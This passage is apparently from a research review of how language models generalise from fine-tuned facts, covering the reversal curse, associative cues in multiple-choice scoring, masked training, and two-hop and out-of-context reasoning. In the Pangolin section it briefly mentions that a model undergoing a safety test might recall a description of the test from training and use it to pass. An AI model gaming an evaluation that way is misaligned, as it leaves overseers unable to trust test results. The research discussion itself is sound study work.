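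The reduced-cue version may reduce associative cues more for questions about properties than for questions about categories. A category question with 64 options would need a branch containing at least 64 of the 110 categories in one copy. Such a branch would be as broad as "animals" or "objects", so a network could still use associations to tell a bird from a fish. Property questions allow narrower branches, because a category can have up to six properties of its own, so as few as 11 categories might supply 64 options.

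### Separating the rule from the guess

A simple formula shows how far a score can fall when only the cues change. Suppose a model answers a share r of the questions by applying the rule and guesses on the others, and that each guess is right with probability g. Then

accuracy = r + (1 − r)g

Associative cues raise g, the chance that the model answers correctly when it doesn't apply the rule. If the cues let the model narrow the 64 options to two, one of which is right, g is 1/2. Without cues, g is 1/64. A model that applies the rule to a fifth of the questions scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 60% with the cues and 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/64 = 21% without them. Removing the cues lowers its score by 39 percentage points, although it applies the rule just as often.

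| Share answered by rule (r) | Association leaves 2 options | Association leaves 8 options | No cues, 64 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 56% | 51% |

A model that never applies the rule can score 50% with strong cues, almost the same score as a model that applies it half the time without cues. The usual correction for guessing doesn't distinguish the two, because it sets g to the chance level. For the score of 60%, it would estimate r at 0.59, three times the true value.

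Reducing the cues gives a better estimate of r. As long as the model's guesses are no worse than random, r can't be higher than the corrected score. For the model with r = 0.2, this upper limit is 0.59 when association leaves two options and 0.29 when it leaves eight. The lower limit is still zero, because a score of 30% could come entirely from association that leaves three or four options. A reduced-cue test can therefore rule out frequent use of the rule more easily than it can prove that the model uses the rule at all.

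The formula assumes that each answer comes from either the rule or a guess. But if a model picks its most probable option, as in the fine-tuning study, weak influences from both can combine to produce a right answer that neither would have produced alone. The formula also assumes that the rule never gives a wrong answer and that g describes the questions the rule leaves unanswered, which may be the ones with the weakest cues.

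In the worked example, association never rules out the right answer. If it ruled out the right answer a fifth of the time and still left two options, g would be 0.4 instead of 0.5. For an exceptional case, such as a bird that can't fly, association could lower g below chance.

The assumption most open to doubt is that r stays the same when the options change.

### When the right answer has close neighbours

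A hypothetical network has learned to reverse relations and uses no associative shortcut. It applies the rule to 80% of the questions and picks an answer at random for the rest. For half of the questions where it applies the rule, it has stored the trained fact exactly. For the other half, it has stored the fact imprecisely, so reversing it only narrows the answer to a group of 16 similar entities. This imprecision is expected in a network that gives similar entities similar representations.

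If the distractors come from distant branches, the right answer is the only member of the group among the options, so the blurred memory is good enough and the network scores 80%. If the other 15 members are also among the options, the network has to guess between them, and its score falls to 43%. The score fell about as much in the earlier example, where the new options removed a shortcut. This network was applying the rule all along, and its score falls because the new options require a more precise memory.

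Which of the two scores better measures this network's ability depends on what the test is for. The 43% score is too low if we want to know whether the network has learned to reverse relations, and the 80% score is too high if we want to know how often it can name the right bird.

The rephrased questions could help separate the two explanations because they need no inference. If scores on them also fell with same-branch options, this would suggest that those options require more precise memory of the facts. Stable scores would be harder to interpret, because a network may store a fact precisely in the direction it learned it and only vaguely in the other.

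### What the retrieval condition controls for

In each version of the test, the baseline network and the network with retrieval are given the same questions and options, so a difference between their scores can't come from one having an easier test. It also can't come from one network predicting more words during training, because that number is the same for both.

The formula predicts that retrieval's advantage will look larger when cues are weaker, even if retrieval helps just as much as before. Write r_b for the share of questions that the baseline answers by rule and r_o for the corresponding share with oracle retrieval. If both networks guess equally well, the difference between their scores is

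(r_o − r_b)(1 − g)

With r_b = 0.2 and r_o = 0.5, the baseline scores 60% and retrieval scores 75% when association leaves two options. Without cues, they score 21% and 51%. Removing the cues doubles retrieval's advantage from 15 points to 30, because the baseline can no longer guess many of the answers that retrieval supplies.

This agrees with the pattern that Lampinen and colleagues describe. It is also evidence against one version of the harder-options explanation. If same-branch options had reduced both networks' use of the rule by the same proportion and left g unchanged, the gap in percentage points would have narrowed. But with blurred memories, closely related options would hurt the baseline more, because it has to rely on its weights while the network with retrieval can read the exact sentence in its context. The gap could then widen without any change in associative guessing.

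Retrieval can also introduce a co-occurrence cue. A document that states "eagles are a type of raptor" puts both words in the network's context, while most of the other 63 options may not appear there. Same-branch distractors do little to reduce this cue unless the retrieved documents mention them too. On syllogisms, retrieval may supply too little information, because the method guarantees only one relevant document and the two premises may be in different documents.

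Lampinen and colleagues ran further controls on their simpler benchmarks. Neither larger training batches nor retrieving only irrelevant documents produced the benefit of retrieval, so retrieval is unlikely to help merely by adding text. These controls do not show whether the network applies a rule to the relevant document or picks out a nearby word, and their networks were not trained on the semantic structure benchmark.

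Estimating g directly would require a different experiment. The experimenters could delete every statement of the premise, such as "eagles are a type of raptor", and keep the attributes that eagles and raptors share. If no other facts implied the answer, the model couldn't use the rule to reach it, so any success above chance would have to come from association. The estimate would probably be somewhat low, because deleting the premise also removes sentences in which "eagle" and "raptor" occur together.

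Another approach is to remove the answer options, so the model has no shortlist to narrow. Chaudhry and colleagues asked for complete lists of answers on this benchmark. Plain fine-tuning did so poorly, even with conclusions added to the training data, that they gave their comparison models extra training with rewards for correct answers. We would expect poor results if multiple-choice questions had turned weak associations into right answers. But writing a complete list is also harder than choosing one item from it, whether or not the model uses the rule.

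## Reversed questions with and without another route to the answer

A reversed question can test the rule with almost no associative cues if the fact behind it is unconnected to anything else in the training text. When researchers first tried this in 2023, language models failed almost completely. Later experiments gave models another way to reach the answer, such as written reasoning, a different training objective or a set of related facts, and scores often rose. A higher score could mean that the model had learned to reverse facts or that it had reached the answer without reversing them.

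### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first in 30 of the facts, and the description always came first in 30 others. Another 30 appeared in both orders, to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, but no sentence connected one celebrity with another.

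When a question followed the trained order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced 96.7% of the names and 50.0% of the descriptions. When the question reversed the order, its scores were 0.0% and 0.1%. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a Llama-1 model from Meta failed in the same way. However, GPT-4 could reverse a fact that was in its prompt.

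Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. This test of association is more sensitive because a weak link from the film to its director should make the name more probable even if the model never produces it. They found no such increase. In 11 of 12 training runs, the right name was slightly less probable on average than the random one, though no single difference was statistically significant.

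Their tentative explanation is that training on "A is B" changes the model's representation of A to include information about B. It need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the training loss depends only on predicting B from A.

In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models on 1,100 instructions of the form "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>", with worked examples for 1,000 of them. They then tested the models on the other 100 questions. The models scored below 7%, compared with over 80% when the training instructions had put the question first. The main text attributes the low score to chance, but a footnote adds that 7% is more than a model would get by repeating trained answers at random. The answers are semantically related to the questions, so a model can do better by choosing a trained answer that suits the question.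 For example, if it is asked for a favourite childhood book and picks at random from 15 book titles, it will be right about 7% of the time. The footnote thus describes a weak associative cue in one of the first reversal experiments.

Cues can also lower a score. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the celebrity test with four options, their fine-tuned model scored near zero, far below chance, because it always chose names it had learned to produce in training, regardless of the description. A score near zero on this test therefore reflects both a failure to reverse and a bias toward certain names.

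Berglund and colleagues' best-known example uses real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This result is harder to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of these facts GPT-4 saw in both orders, so its correct answers to the reversed questions could come from ordinary recall.

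### Practice with 19,800 reversals

GPT-3 may have seen too few reversals to learn the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Latent learning* by training transformers from scratch on a benchmark called simple reversals. The benchmark has 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with a matching reverse relation. The training data contains 20,000 forward facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them, leaving 200 reversals for the test. Random words before and after each fact vary the wording, and 12.5% of the training sequences contain a fact together with its reverse.

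The trained network could recall forward facts after unfamiliar opening words, and it could reverse a fact in its context. But its accuracy on the 200 withheld reversals was close to zero, even though it had been trained on the other 99% of reversals. Memorising each reversal as a separate fact was enough to reduce the training loss, so training did not require the network to connect a reversal with its forward version.

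This result is weaker evidence about association than it might seem. Each entity comes first in 20 forward facts and, on average, second in another 20, so it appears alongside about 40 others. A network that named one of these at random would be right about 2.5% of the time. Even a strong link between entities that appear together would therefore barely raise the score.

### Reasoning around a reversal

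Chaudhry and colleagues tested strict reversals and non-strict ones, which a model can also work out from other facts. They used a version of the semantic structure benchmark with seven categories, copied 50 times under new names. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7,140 documents about this benchmark and on another 7,140 about a second hierarchy of the same shape, with different names and some different kinds of property.

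Gemini then learned to reason in writing before answering, but only on questions about the first hierarchy. A teacher model that was given the right answers wrote sample reasoning for a handful of questions. After training on these samples, Gemini practised on 974 prompts and received rewards for correct answers. Questions about the second hierarchy test whether this practice taught a way of reasoning that carries over to other facts.

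Chaudhry and colleagues compared the reasoning model with three alternatives. The first was fine-tuning with rewards but no written reasoning. The second was the same procedure after augmentation, which adds a language model's conclusions to the training text. The third was in-context learning with all the training documents in the prompt.

| | First hierarchy | Second hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-strict reversals | Reasoning does much better than augmentation | Reasoning does about as well as before, and augmentation no better than fine-tuning |
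| Strict reversals | Augmentation does better than fine-tuning and reasoning | Reasoning does better than augmentation but much worse than in-context learning |

Augmentation's lead on strict reversals was probably due to copied test questions, and it disappeared on the second hierarchy. Reasoning kept its advantage there, so the model had learned something more general than facts about the first hierarchy. On questions that need several facts, reasoning sometimes scored as well as in-context learning.

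These comparisons use the F1 score, which combines the share of valid answers the model lists with the share of its listed answers that are valid. F1 also counts answers stated in training, but Chaudhry and colleagues report that their other measures, including one restricted to withheld answers, lead to similar conclusions.

The reasoning model also made some progress on the celebrity facts, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer. Chaudhry and colleagues first dealt with the model's preference for familiar names by having it practise producing all 120 names without any description. Plain fine-tuning still failed, even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model succeeded more often as the number of attempts grew, but its success rate on a single attempt stayed low.

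In one successful answer, the model was asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It went through more than 20 people, recalling each one's description and rejecting them until it reached Dominic Mullins. Each step used a fact in its trained order, from name to description, so the model answered the reversed question without having to recall a name from a description.

This search fails if the right name never comes up or if the model recalls a description incorrectly. In one answer, it credited two different people with writing the same series of mystery novels. The search also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. If the model checks 30 of 120 names at random, it will find the right one only a quarter of the time.

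### Association as a different route

A strict question can still contain associative cues. The fact that raptors and eagles both have wings may make "eagles" a more likely answer, even though it doesn't prove that raptors include eagles.

Written reasoning makes it easier to tell the two routes apart. A model that works out an answer from several facts can state them, and we can check whether they support the conclusion. A model that relies on association should tend to offer answers closely related to the right one, whether or not they are correct. The Kraken search shows little sign of association. Another record-breaking free-diver would have been the obvious answer by association, but the model mentioned him only after it had found Mullins. This is a single example, which Chaudhry and colleagues chose because the model succeeded.

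The reasoning model's single-attempt score on the celebrity facts was very close to its score on strict reversals in the second hierarchy, even though association should have helped more with the hierarchy, because its categories share attributes and the celebrities do not. The comparison is rough, because the two tests measure success differently and the model had practised reasoning on other celebrities.

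It is also unclear how association could lead from "raptors" to "eagles" in a model that has only learned to continue text from left to right. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) demonstrate one way in *RECALL*. They trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, the network produced 79 and then 155, although 155 had always come before 264 in training. The repeated 79 led it back to the start of the sequence. Accuracy reached 100% in nearly all versions of this experiment.

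Ordinary articles often repeat names and category words, so they may contain many such loops. Berglund and colleagues' one-sentence documents contain none. Loops are less useful when the repeated word has several possible continuations. Nwadike and colleagues found that with n continuations, the chance of producing the intended one falls to about 1/n. The word for a large category would therefore rarely lead a model to one particular member, although the link might still help it choose between four fixed options.

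### Training a model to fill in the first name

Some training methods do produce correct reversals. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies masked training, which hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the network to restore them using the text on both sides. It also adapts this method for a left-to-right model, which is given a sentence with hidden words and trained to predict the complete sentence that follows.

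They fine-tuned BERT-Large, which reads in both directions, and Gemma 3 4B, which reads left to right, on the celebrities and on a set of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They trained small networks from scratch on simple reversals. In each data set, most facts appeared in both directions, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

| Data | Masked training | Left-to-right training with a masked copy | First entity never hidden |
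|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column explains the other two. Filling the gap in "___ are a type of raptor" means predicting "eagles" from "raptor", the same prediction the reversed question requires. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the first entity, the networks were not trained on this prediction and failed every reversal. In a further experiment, a masked network that was never trained to restore the second entity couldn't produce it even in a forward question, although the word had been visible throughout training.

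Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the successful networks had learned only that two names go together. They reversed the sentence but kept the relation the same, as in "glon are more dangerous than ___". A network that relied only on this association would fill the gap with "femp", but the networks never did.

On the nonsense comparisons, the masked network gave the first entity in 60.2% of true reversals and in none of the false ones, so it must have used the relation or the word order. The same result on simple reversals is weaker evidence of this. The size of that data set implies that every entity comes first in one fact for each relation, so the false question already had a memorised answer. A network with a strong association between the two names could still have given the memorised answer. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not run the probe on the semantic structure data, where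 association is most likely to help, because its sentences don't allow a comparable false version.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for signs that the networks stored a fact and its reverse together. The internal activity for the two was far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not reliably tell whether a step from a fact led to its reverse or to certain other facts. They conclude that the networks probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a linear test could have missed a more complex connection.

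### Two results on the same benchmark

Coda-Forno and colleagues report that ordinary next-word training gives reversal scores near 0% across their data sets, including the semantic structure benchmark, on which Lampinen and colleagues had found above-chance reversals. Coda-Forno and colleagues counted a reversal as correct if the model produced the right entity, while Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities of four fixed options.

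Suppose the answer withheld from training is "eagles". After "raptors include", a model gives "hawks" a probability of 40%, because its training text states that raptors include hawks. It gives "eagles" 2% and each of three distractors 1%. The model passes the multiple-choice test because it ranks "eagles" above the distractors, but it fails the generation test because it produces "hawks", which is true but wasn't the withheld answer. Lampinen and colleagues' test doesn't use true answers like "hawks" as distractors.

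If the scoring format explains the difference, it should matter only where a weak cue exists. The earlier results fit this pattern.

| | Isolated facts | Connected facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model produces the answer | Berglund and colleagues: 0.0% and 0.1% | Coda-Forno and colleagues: near 0% |
| Researchers compare probabilities | Berglund and colleagues: right name no more probable than a random one | Lampinen and colleagues: above chance |

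The poor results of plain fine-tuning when Chaudhry and colleagues asked for lists of answers also fit.

The scoring format is therefore a likely explanation, but these studies don't prove it. Coda-Forno and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B, while Lampinen and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained it for far fewer steps at a higher learning rate. Masked training produced many correct reversals on the semantic structure data under the stricter scoring, so that format doesn't make the questions impossible. Scoring one fine-tuned model both ways would separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

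### Word order and the meaning of relations

Most reversal tests both swap the order of the entities and replace the relation with its inverse, as in going from "eagles are a type of raptor" to "raptors include eagles". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to separate these two changes by training GPT-2-style networks from scratch on short paragraphs about invented people.

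Each paragraph describes three people. For example, Adam is the father of Ben, Ben is a friend of Carl, and each has a job. Most training paragraphs also state the reverse facts, such as "Ben is the son of Adam", but 500 test paragraphs leave them out. For those 500, answering "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the inverse relation, although the order is still from Adam to Ben, as in training. "Who is the father of Ben?" uses the stated relation but requires going from Ben to Adam.

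The networks did much better on questions that kept the order. The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as friendship, where the inverse is the same as the original. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reversal failures come mainly from word order, not from failing to understand inverse relations. They also trained a diffusion model, which restores hidden words instead of predicting the next one, and found almost no difference between the two orders. This agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' results for masked training.

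Another of their tests is less convincing because neither of its two questions reverses the other. "What is the job of Adam?" and "Adam's job is what?" both give the person and ask for the job. The networks saw job facts in both orders, and their forward and reverse scores were nearly identical, which Zhu and colleagues take as evidence that training in both orders removes the problem.

Association could also explain the high scores on inverse relations. Adam comes before only one other person in the test facts, so a network could answer "Who is the son of Adam?" by naming whoever follows Adam, without knowing how fathers relate to sons. With 2,000 training samples, the networks answered over 95% of these questions correctly. But the same networks scored near 0% when given a fact about new people in the prompt and asked to complete its inverse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks trained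 on little data rely on co-occurrence or weak memorisation.

The networks did sharply better on new people as the training data grew. With 10,000 samples and ten differently worded paragraphs for each, they completed 95% of inverse relations and 97% of symmetric ones. With one paragraph for each sample, they completed 13.5% and 18.7%. A pretrained GPT-2 small stayed below 40% with 30,000 samples and reached about 99% with 50,000. Zhu and colleagues interpret these jumps as the point where a network learns a reusable rule, though most of their results come from single training runs.

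The studies largely agree that models can often reverse a fact in their prompt but rarely reverse one stored in their weights, unless training has made them predict the missing entity from the other one. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to word order, and Coda-Forno and colleagues attribute them to the choice of prediction targets. These explanations are nearly equivalent for a left-to-right model, because word order determines which entity it predicts from which. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture also contributes, by storing facts as rigid links from one item to another. But transformers can produce reversals after masked training, so the architecture alone can't be the cause.

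They disagree more about what a correct reversal shows. Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that a network may only have stored a second entry for the reverse direction. Zhu and colleagues take success with new people as evidence that the network has learned what the relation means. But they acknowledge that shallow matching could solve some of their prompts. In "Adam is the father of Ben. Ben is the son of", Adam is the only other person named, so the network can answer by copying his name.

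In the hardest test by Zhu and colleagues, the prompt states that Adam is the father of Ben and Ben is the father of Carl, and the network has to complete "Adam is the grandfather of". With 100,000 training samples it was right 47.6% of the time, up from near zero with 50,000. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the network starting to learn a more complex rule. But a network that had only learned to name one of the other two people in the prompt would score about 50%. Counting how often the wrong answer was Ben would help distinguish these explanations.

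## True and false conclusions drawn from newly learned facts

A reversed fact is true whenever the original is, so a reversal test can only measure how often a model draws a correct conclusion. Associations can also lead to conclusions that don't follow. Researchers have tested how often this happens by fine-tuning models on invented facts and checking which other statements the models then treat as true.

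### Four Parisians who speak Mandarin

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open language models on sentences about 100 people with made-up names. In one data set, 20 people live in each of five cities. The training text includes everyone's city but the language of only four people per city. The four in Paris, for example, all speak French. The researchers then tested the models on the languages of the other 16 people in each city, such as Raul, who lives in Paris.

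Another data set keeps the same cities and languages but pairs them wrongly, so that Parisians speak Mandarin and Berliners speak French. Three other data sets pair unrelated attributes: country of birth with programming language, profession with a disliked colour, and sport with a type of music.

Each question has ten candidate answers, such as the five cities and the five languages. Huang and colleagues rank the candidates by the probability the model gives them and report the average rank of the expected answer, counting from 0. The expected answer is the one that fits the pairing in the training text, even if that pairing is false. A random order would average 4.5. A model that ranks all the languages above the cities, but in the same order for everyone, averages 2.0, because each language is the expected answer for a fifth of the people. To score reliably below 2.0, a model has to use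 what it learned about each person.

| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

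All five models did almost perfectly with the true pairing. With the other four pairings, 17 of the 20 scores are below 2.0 and ten are below 1. Gemma's 0.19 for the wrong languages means the expected answer came first at least 81% of the time, because every miss adds at least 1 to the total. After learning that four Parisians speak Mandarin, Gemma usually gave Mandarin as the language of the other Parisians too.

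Scores close to 2.0 deserve less weight. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best score on the test questions, which makes the results look somewhat better than they are. Some scores also varied widely between runs. For example, Qwen's 4.55 has a standard error of 2.33.

The models had already learned in pretraining that Parisians speak French, so they only had to connect Raul with Paris. With the wrong languages, the same knowledge made the expected answer less likely. The better scores for true languages therefore don't show that the models treated true pairings differently. The three unrelated pairings are a better test because earlier knowledge has little effect on the answers, and most of the models still extended those pairings to new people.

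Huang and colleagues also tried real names from PopQA, a large question-answering data set. They paired ten birthplaces at random with ten sports and included the sport for half of the 500 people. A model that knew only that the answer was a sport would average 4.5. The five models scored between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's 2.29 has a standard error of 4.26 and so means very little.

Huang and colleagues call the result generalisation when the languages are true and hallucination when they are not. But the training text does not entail that Raul speaks French either, since some Parisians don't. In both cases, the model extends a pattern from four people to 16 more. A reader who knew nothing about the world would find the evidence for Mandarin as good as the evidence for French. The two conclusions differ only in whether the pattern holds outside the training text, and the model can't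 learn that from the text.

### How gradient descent extends a pairing to new people

Huang and colleagues trace both results to the same property of gradient descent, using a transformer with a single attention layer, which is small enough to analyse. Its input is a person, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an end marker, and its output is a score for every possible answer. Attention determines how much each input word counts. A value matrix, W_V, turns each word into a hidden vector, and an output matrix, W_O, turns hidden vectors into scores.

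Multiplying the two matrices gives a table W, with one cell for each pairing of an answer with an input word. If attention is fixed and gives the person and the relation equal weight, the score of answer a for person s and relation r is

W(a, s) + W(a, r)

This is a sum of parts, like the responses of Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models. The relation's part is the same for every person, so "speaks" can raise all the languages above the cities but can't favor different languages for different people. The language predicted for Raul therefore depends on his own cells, such as W(French, Raul), and the training sentences don't include which language he speaks.

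Huang and colleagues compared a factorised version of the network, which trains W_O and W_V separately, with a combined version, which trains W directly. Both can represent the same tables if the hidden vectors are long enough. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairings, the training data contained one complete example of each pairing. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised one answered the test questions.

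In the combined version, the sentence "Raul lives in Paris" changes Raul's cell for every language by the same amount, so the languages stay tied. Huang and colleagues prove that this version never does better than guessing among the languages if all its answers start with equal weights.

The factorised version behaves differently because people share the output matrix. Suppose Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. To learn both facts, the network moves Alice's hidden vector towards the output vectors for Paris and French, and moves those two vectors towards hers. As a result, the vectors for Paris and French come to point in similar directions. When the network then learns that Raul lives in Paris, his vector moves towards Paris and therefore also towards French.

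The general argument uses norms, which measure the size of a table. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its loss by making the scores larger, so the long-run result depends on the direction in which the weights grow. Huang and colleagues relate this direction to the smallest table that puts every training answer ahead of its rivals by at least 1. For the combined version, this is the table with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared cells. For the factorised version, it is the table with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Its two matrices are trained separately, and half the sum of their squared weights is never less than the nuclear norm of their product.

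A simplified table shows how the norms differ. Alice has a 1 for Paris and a 1 for French. Raul has a 1 for Paris, and his cell for French is open.

| Value in Raul's French cell | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest when the cell stays at 0, and the nuclear norm is smallest when it is 1. Minimizing the nuclear norm also filled in the cell for the eagle's wings in the bird table. Replacing "French" with "Java" would not change any of these numbers, so the theory predicts true and false conclusions equally.

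Huang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead the expected answer will be for a new person. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, its lead is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per pairing whose language the text gives, and m_test is the number whose language it omits. With 4 and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5, half the margin required for the training answers. Even a single example produces a positive lead, and any positive lead puts the expected answer first. This fits the finding that four examples were often enough for the language models.

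For the factorised version, the proof shows that training moves towards a point that meets the basic conditions for a minimum, but it doesn't show that this point is the minimum. The theory doesn't cover pretraining or multiple layers, and it can't explain why OLMo scored 0.15 and Qwen 3.63 on the same pairing of countries and programming languages.

It does show that a model can answer correctly without an intermediate step. The question about Raul can be answered by combining two facts, one linking Raul to Paris and one linking Paris to French, but a network with one attention layer has no later layer in which to use "Paris" after finding it. Huang and colleagues describe the model's method as a shortcut around the two layers that combining facts this way normally requires.

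### The Pangolin experiment

A better-known experiment raises the same question about two-step answers. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 models on descriptions of invented chatbots. Some documents state that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and others state that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, but none links Latent with German. Yet when the prompt contained an English question and asked how Latent's AI would reply, GPT-3 sometimes answered in German.

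Berglund and colleagues call it out-of-context reasoning when a model uses facts from its training that are not in the prompt. They studied it because a model undergoing a safety test might recall a description of the test from its training and use it to pass.

The study had seven test chatbots, each with its own task, such as giving a country's telephone code or the opposite of an adjective. Training on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description had no clear effect, even when the prompt named the chatbot. Accuracy was at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. The largest GPT-3 model reached 17% when trained on 300 paraphrases instead, and about 37% when the training data also included worked examples from three other chatbots.

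Some of this success requires little more than association. The easiest chatbot to imitate was Quokka, which answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The largest GPT-3 gave this answer every time, and even the smallest did so 60% of the time. When imitating the chatbot that gives telephone codes, the largest GPT-3 was right 60% of the time. This is harder to explain by copying, because the descriptions contain no worked examples of the task. But an association between the chatbot's name and telephone codes could be enough to select the task, and GPT-3 could then use what it had already learned about countries.

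Accuracy was much lower when the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example by its company. The best average was 9%, from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-1, and scores were close to zero on almost every task except answering in German. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which Berglund and colleagues say can't be explained without out-of-context reasoning. With another wording, the largest GPT-3 never answered in German even when the prompt named Pangolin directly, which required one step instead of two, so its ability to combine facts is not dependable.

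### Whether a chain of associations is enough

Lampinen and colleagues reply in *Latent learning* that associative cues may lead the model to the answer, even if this takes several associations in a row. For example, "Latent" would lead to "Pangolin", and "Pangolin" to German. They do not test this explanation. They add that success rates in studies like this are usually low.

The low scores are a good reason to doubt that models do this well. But they don't help much in choosing between the two explanations, because either weak inference or weak association would produce low scores.

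The two explanations are also more similar than they sound, since a chain of associations links Latent, Pangolin and German, just as the inference does. But only the inference depends on how they are related. The sentence "Latent sued Pangolin" would associate the two names as strongly as "Latent makes Pangolin", but it gives no reason to expect Latent's AI to respond in German.

A simpler explanation, which requires no chain of inference, is that the fine-tuned models may have become more likely to answer in German for any invented AI product. The training text describes a German-speaking chatbot in 300 ways, and one of the worked examples shows another chatbot answering in French.

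Berglund and colleagues report a control for this kind of general effect in a separate experiment with rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 wrote film reviews as Pangolin and received up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 for writing in German. After 500 training steps, models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time. Control models, trained on the same text without those descriptions, never discovered the German bonus. The descriptions therefore mattered, but deleting them removes the association along with the fact. Rewards can also make a rare response common, so even a weak association might have been enough. The prompt named Pangolin, so the experiment tested only one step.

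*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) provides better evidence about chains. The researchers invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They put the two facts in separate documents, with 30 paraphrases of each. For 450 of the chains, training also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written reasoning. The test used the other 243 chains.

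Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models recalled the separate facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, the right city was also no more probable than a city that answered another question.

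"Russ" appeared with "Hay" and "Hay" with "Showing", so a chain of associations should have made "Showing" at least slightly more likely, but it didn't. This result counts against both Lampinen and colleagues' and Berglund and colleagues' explanations of Pangolin. It doesn't rule out either explanation, because the Pangolin study had ten times as many paraphrases, far fewer competing chains and an answer, German, that the models already knew well.

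Huang and colleagues' mechanism would not help here. It linked Raul to French because other people in the training text lived in Paris and spoke French. Nobody else is married to Hay, so the association with Showing has no similar person to spread from.

Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the models stored the facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes its layers in sequence, so it has to find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that stores Hay's birthplace. If the order were random, about half the chains would still work by luck. Training the first facts only in the lower layers and the second facts only in higher ones made no difference to accuracy. Neither did an extra training signal that rewarded the network for representing Hay internally.

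The models answered some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues count this as composing facts, but they also suggest a simpler cause: the model may learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ". "Russ" would then be an associative cue, since the model could answer without a second step.

They also had some success with 11 chains in the prompt and no fine-tuning. A model that picked a birth city from the prompt at random would be right about 9% of the time, so a score above zero does not prove inference in this setting.

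### One invented fact and one familiar one

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when the second fact was real. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favorite language or when it first appeared. Across 17 data sets, the models recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, they correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both facts, or roughly 30% of those for which they recalled the real fact.

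Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can definitely perform two-step reasoning internally, because no shortcut could produce a score above chance in this test. The test rules out a remembered answer and a direct link between Nadia and Scala's creator, Martin Odersky, but not a chain of associations from Nadia to Scala to Odersky.

Asking varied questions only partly rules out association as the explanation for correct answers. Association with Scala alone can't explain why a model answers one question with a person's name and another with a year, but two associations combined can. If "Nadia" makes everything connected with Scala more likely, and "creator" makes people's names more likely, Odersky gets the largest combined increase. A stricter test would ask about two relations with the same type of answer. For example, if Nadia were born in Australia, the capital of her birth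 country would be Canberra and its largest city Sydney. Both are cities associated with Australia, so a model would have to use the relation in the question to choose correctly each time.

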